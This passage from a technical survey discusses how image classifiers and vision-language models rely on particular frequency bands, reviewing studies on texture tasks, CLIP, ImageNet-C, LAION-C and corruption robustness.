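If everything is equally far away, $t$ is constant and real fog only reduces contrast and changes brightness. On a road, nearby cars stay clear while distant ones fade, so the difference image also contains the outlines of objects at different distances. The benchmark's fog instead adds a random cloud pattern unrelated to the scene. Both are strongest at low frequencies, but only real fog hides objects according to their distance.

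### Tissue, fabrics and terrain

The same fog can be harmless for one task and very harmful for another. Şirin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with tasks in which texture matters more than an object's outline. These included classifying slides of bowel tissue into 14 types, fabrics into 27 and ground surfaces into 40.

They applied the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to each whole image and grouped the coefficients into diagonals, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. In one test, they removed more and more diagonals from both training and test images and trained a new network each time. In another, they removed a single diagonal from the test images and used the drop in accuracy to measure how much the network relied on those frequencies.

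Networks trained on the ordinary images relied on a few of the lowest-frequency components for most of their accuracy. Removing these components improved performance on uncorrupted images by up to 10%. Fine detail was therefore more useful, but the networks had not learned to use it fully. Şirin and colleagues call this reliance a low-frequency shortcut and attribute it to easily learned background cues, such as shading and camera effects.

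For terrain, most of the benefit came from removing the first diagonal. Removing one diagonal raised ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six training settings, from 69.0% to 76.0%, and removing four raised it only to 76.8%. The first diagonal has a single coefficient per colour channel, the channel's average, so the main shortcut was apparently the picture's overall colour and brightness. The 17 diagonals removed for fabrics hold waves of up to about 8 cycles across the picture and make up only 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel.

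The networks were vulnerable to fog because they relied on low frequencies. Even the mildest fog reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the low-frequency components recovered up to 40% under fog, but the networks still did much worse than on clean images because fog also weakens fine detail. Under blur, removing these components helped in some cases and hurt in others, since the networks had come to depend on the detail that blur destroys.

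On CIFAR-10, models relied on a wider range of frequencies in the lower half of the spectrum than on the texture tasks, and mild fog barely lowered accuracy. Removing low components improved clean accuracy by only 0.6%. The strength of the fog may partly explain the contrast with the texture tasks. The texture images are 224 pixels wide, and with the standard settings, severity-1 fog typically changes pixels nearly four times as much at that size as on CIFAR-10 images. At severities 2 and 3, fog lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more noticeably.

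Şirin and colleagues also filtered the test images, which removes part of the fog, so the recovery may come from that filtering as well as from the networks learning more useful features. The improvement on clean images is better evidence that the networks learned such features. It appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three texture tasks. The exceptions were two vision transformers on fabrics, where the photographs show clothed people and the background varies widely.

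For terrain, the lowest-frequency component's contribution to accuracy rose as images got smaller, from 28% at 224 pixels to 41% at 112 and 47% at 56. Shrinking images to save computation may therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to fog or changes in lighting.

A similar shortcut appeared in ordinary photographs. The NICO++ dataset contains photographs of the same kinds of objects in different surroundings, such as grass, rocks, water or dim light. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on some surroundings and tested it on others. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 8%, presumably because it weakened the link between an object and its usual background.

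A benchmark for terrain or tissue classifiers should include many changes in colour, lighting and contrast. If noise and blur dominate the score, a network that handles these changes poorly could still appear robust.

### Pretrained models on the terrain task

Şirin and colleagues also tested three large pretrained models on terrain: DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images and captions. They left each model unchanged and trained only a final layer to name the surfaces. They measured each contribution in the table by removing one component at a time.

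| Model | Parameters | Contribution of the two lowest components | Effect of removing low components on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | 6% and 5% | Rises by up to 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 840 million | 3% and 2.6% | Steady at first, then falls |
| CLIP | 151 million | 14% and 8% | Falls sharply |

DINOv2 still had a small shortcut, and removing low-frequency components raised its accuracy on corrupted images by up to 4%. DINOv3 had almost no shortcut. CLIP depended heavily on low frequencies and could not compensate when they were removed. Şirin and colleagues suggest that captions encourage this dependence because they describe objects in broad terms. They also note that CLIP was trained with simpler image augmentations.

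The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the models also differ in size, design and training images. CLIP's result may be partly due to unfamiliar input, since a photograph without its low frequencies looks strange and a model with fixed features cannot adapt to it.

On tissue slides, specialised pretraining did not always help. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 84%, compared with 82% for CONCH, a model trained on medical images and text. With the low components removed, the ResNet-50 reached 88%, close to the 90% of Hibou-L, a specialised model more than ten times its size.

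### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP nevertheless handles many changes to ordinary photographs unusually well. To find out why, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared 33 versions of three CLIP models with 28 standard ImageNet models and five models from a robustness leaderboard. Each CLIP version mixed the original model's weights with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet, in varying proportions.

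They used the amplitude test described in the previous section, which gradually replaces one photograph's amplitudes with another's but keeps its phases. On ImageNet, they changed the amplitudes at all frequencies. The CLIP versions whose predictions changed least in this test were the most accurate on corrupted and newly collected images. A straight line fitted to the results often had an $R^2$ of 0.9 or more, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy on clean images was a much poorer predictor for CLIP.

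The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it looks because the 33 versions come from only three models. Many properties of a model probably change smoothly with the mixing proportion, and any of them could correlate with robustness without causing it. The test also alters all frequencies together, so it cannot show which band matters.

Chang and colleagues separated the frequency bands in two CLIP networks, which they tested without further training. Their low band ends at 25% of the maximum frequency and their middle band at 80%. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that most classifiers misclassify.

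| Measure | Band | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a change of fixed size | Low | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| | Middle | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| | High | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy with the low band alone | Low | 62.0% | 4.4% |
| Points gained by adding the band | Middle | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| | High | 1.4 | 6.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the network was most sensitive to the high band, but that band added almost nothing to its accuracy. On ImageNet-A, most of its accuracy came from detail above the low band. The same model can therefore rely on different frequencies for different tasks, and we cannot tell which band it uses from its sensitivity alone.

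The CIFAR-10 column warrants some caution. CLIP takes 224-pixel images, so CIFAR-10 photographs have to be enlarged, which adds no real detail beyond their original 16 cycles in each direction. The low band reaches at least 28 cycles on the larger grid. If Chang and colleagues filtered the enlarged images, their "low" band held nearly everything in the original photographs.

### LAION-C and training on web images

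Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test classifiers on corruptions that were absent from their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does this for models trained on web data. LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, contains blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score may reflect training on similar images.

The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION contains images like those in ImageNet-C. Searches of LAION for the names of the corruptions readily turned up similar pictures. Models did much better on ImageNet-C than on the new LAION-C test. Finally, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections in a network's feature space was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

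The searches show that corrupted web images exist, but not how common they are or how much training on them helps. The difference in difficulty is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues tuned LAION-C until people or a vision transformer could only guess at the highest severity level. Severe distortion could also increase the feature distance, whether or not the training data contained similar images. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without the corrupted web images.

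LAION-C applies six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five levels, to photographs in 16 broad categories. "Mosaic" rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour, and "glitched" shifts strips of the image and its colour channels. The other four redraw the picture in short vertical lines, cover it with shapes, cover it with small stickers, or lighten and darken the squares of a grid.

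Li and colleagues do not analyse the distortions by frequency, but the frequency content of the last one is simple to calculate. Its 14 by 14 grid of squares alternates in brightness, so the pattern repeats seven times across and seven times down a 224-pixel image. If every square changes by the same amount and no pixel reaches its limit, about two thirds of the energy lies in waves with seven cycles in each direction. The rest lies in finer waves that form the edges of the squares. This is a fairly low-frequency change, since an image of this size can hold up to 112 cycles in each direction. The distortion separated old and new models more than any other in the table.

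| Model or observer | All six distortions | Brightness grid | Glitched | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 84.4% | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 80.1% | 65.1% | 42.8% |
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 58.0% |

The human results come from 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best observers overall, so the progress since ResNet-50 extends beyond distortions that are common on the web. The choice of distortions still affects how models rank. GPT-4o leads Gemini 1.5 Pro on average, but Gemini leads on three of the six distortions.

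Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks gave similar but not identical rankings. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite, was 0.66. If there were no ties, the benchmarks ranked about 17% of the pairs of models in opposite orders, or about 130 of 780 pairs.

Further training on the distortions raised one large model's accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. The distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to be classified. However, the test would lose its purpose if developers trained on it, so Li and colleagues ask them not to.

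### ImageNet-C in 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-C to compare methods. Yang and colleagues (2026), whose training method appeared earlier, report the mean corruption error (mCE) for networks ranging from the small MobileNetV2 to ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network.

Their results show that models with the same corruption score can differ on other measures. A wide ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with Mixup both score 71.7 on ImageNet-C, but they score 74.4 and 71.4 respectively on ImageNet-C̄. ConvNeXt with a modern training recipe has an mCE of 53.6, the same as Saikia and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Their clean accuracies are 84.0% and 75.8%, so ConvNeXt loses more accuracy to corruption.

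*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats the corruptions as visual features to remove from a model's internal representation of an image. It tests whether removing them corrects the model's predictions without making its predictions for unaffected images worse.

### Vision-language models

For models that answer questions about images, the most harmful frequencies also depend on the question. Naming the animal in a photograph may need only its rough shape, while reading a chart label needs fine detail. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 such models with 19 corruptions at five severities. On questions the models had answered correctly with clean images, blur reduced their support for the right option the most.

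Their choice of questions probably contributed to this. From 4,000 multiple-choice questions, they selected 849 that varied in content and that three small models answered differently when the images were corrupted. This raised the share of questions about web pages, maps and charts, and lowered the share about general impressions and driving. The result shows that blur is a serious problem for detailed reading, but other questions could produce a different order.

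Corruption turned 23% of the originally correct answers wrong and 10% of the originally wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues interpret most of the changes from wrong to right as instability, because they became more common at higher severities, where the damage to correct answers was also greater. Even when the answer stayed correct, the model's support for it often weakened, which accuracy alone does not measure.

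The scoring formula affects the ranking here too. Falcon2 ranks best by accuracy lost, falling 4.0 points from 44.1% to 40.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL ranks worst, falling 11.5 points from 66.7% to 55.2%. But Qwen2.5-VL still answered more questions about corrupted images correctly.

None of these studies measured how the frontier models of late 2026 perform in each frequency band. Chang and colleagues tested older CLIP networks. Sui and colleagues tested open-weight models and grouped the results by type of corruption. The commercial models in the LAION-C comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and their scores are for whole distortions rather than separate bands. Newer models may have different weaknesses, and a higher average on ImageNet-C or LAION-C would not show which bands they had improved in.
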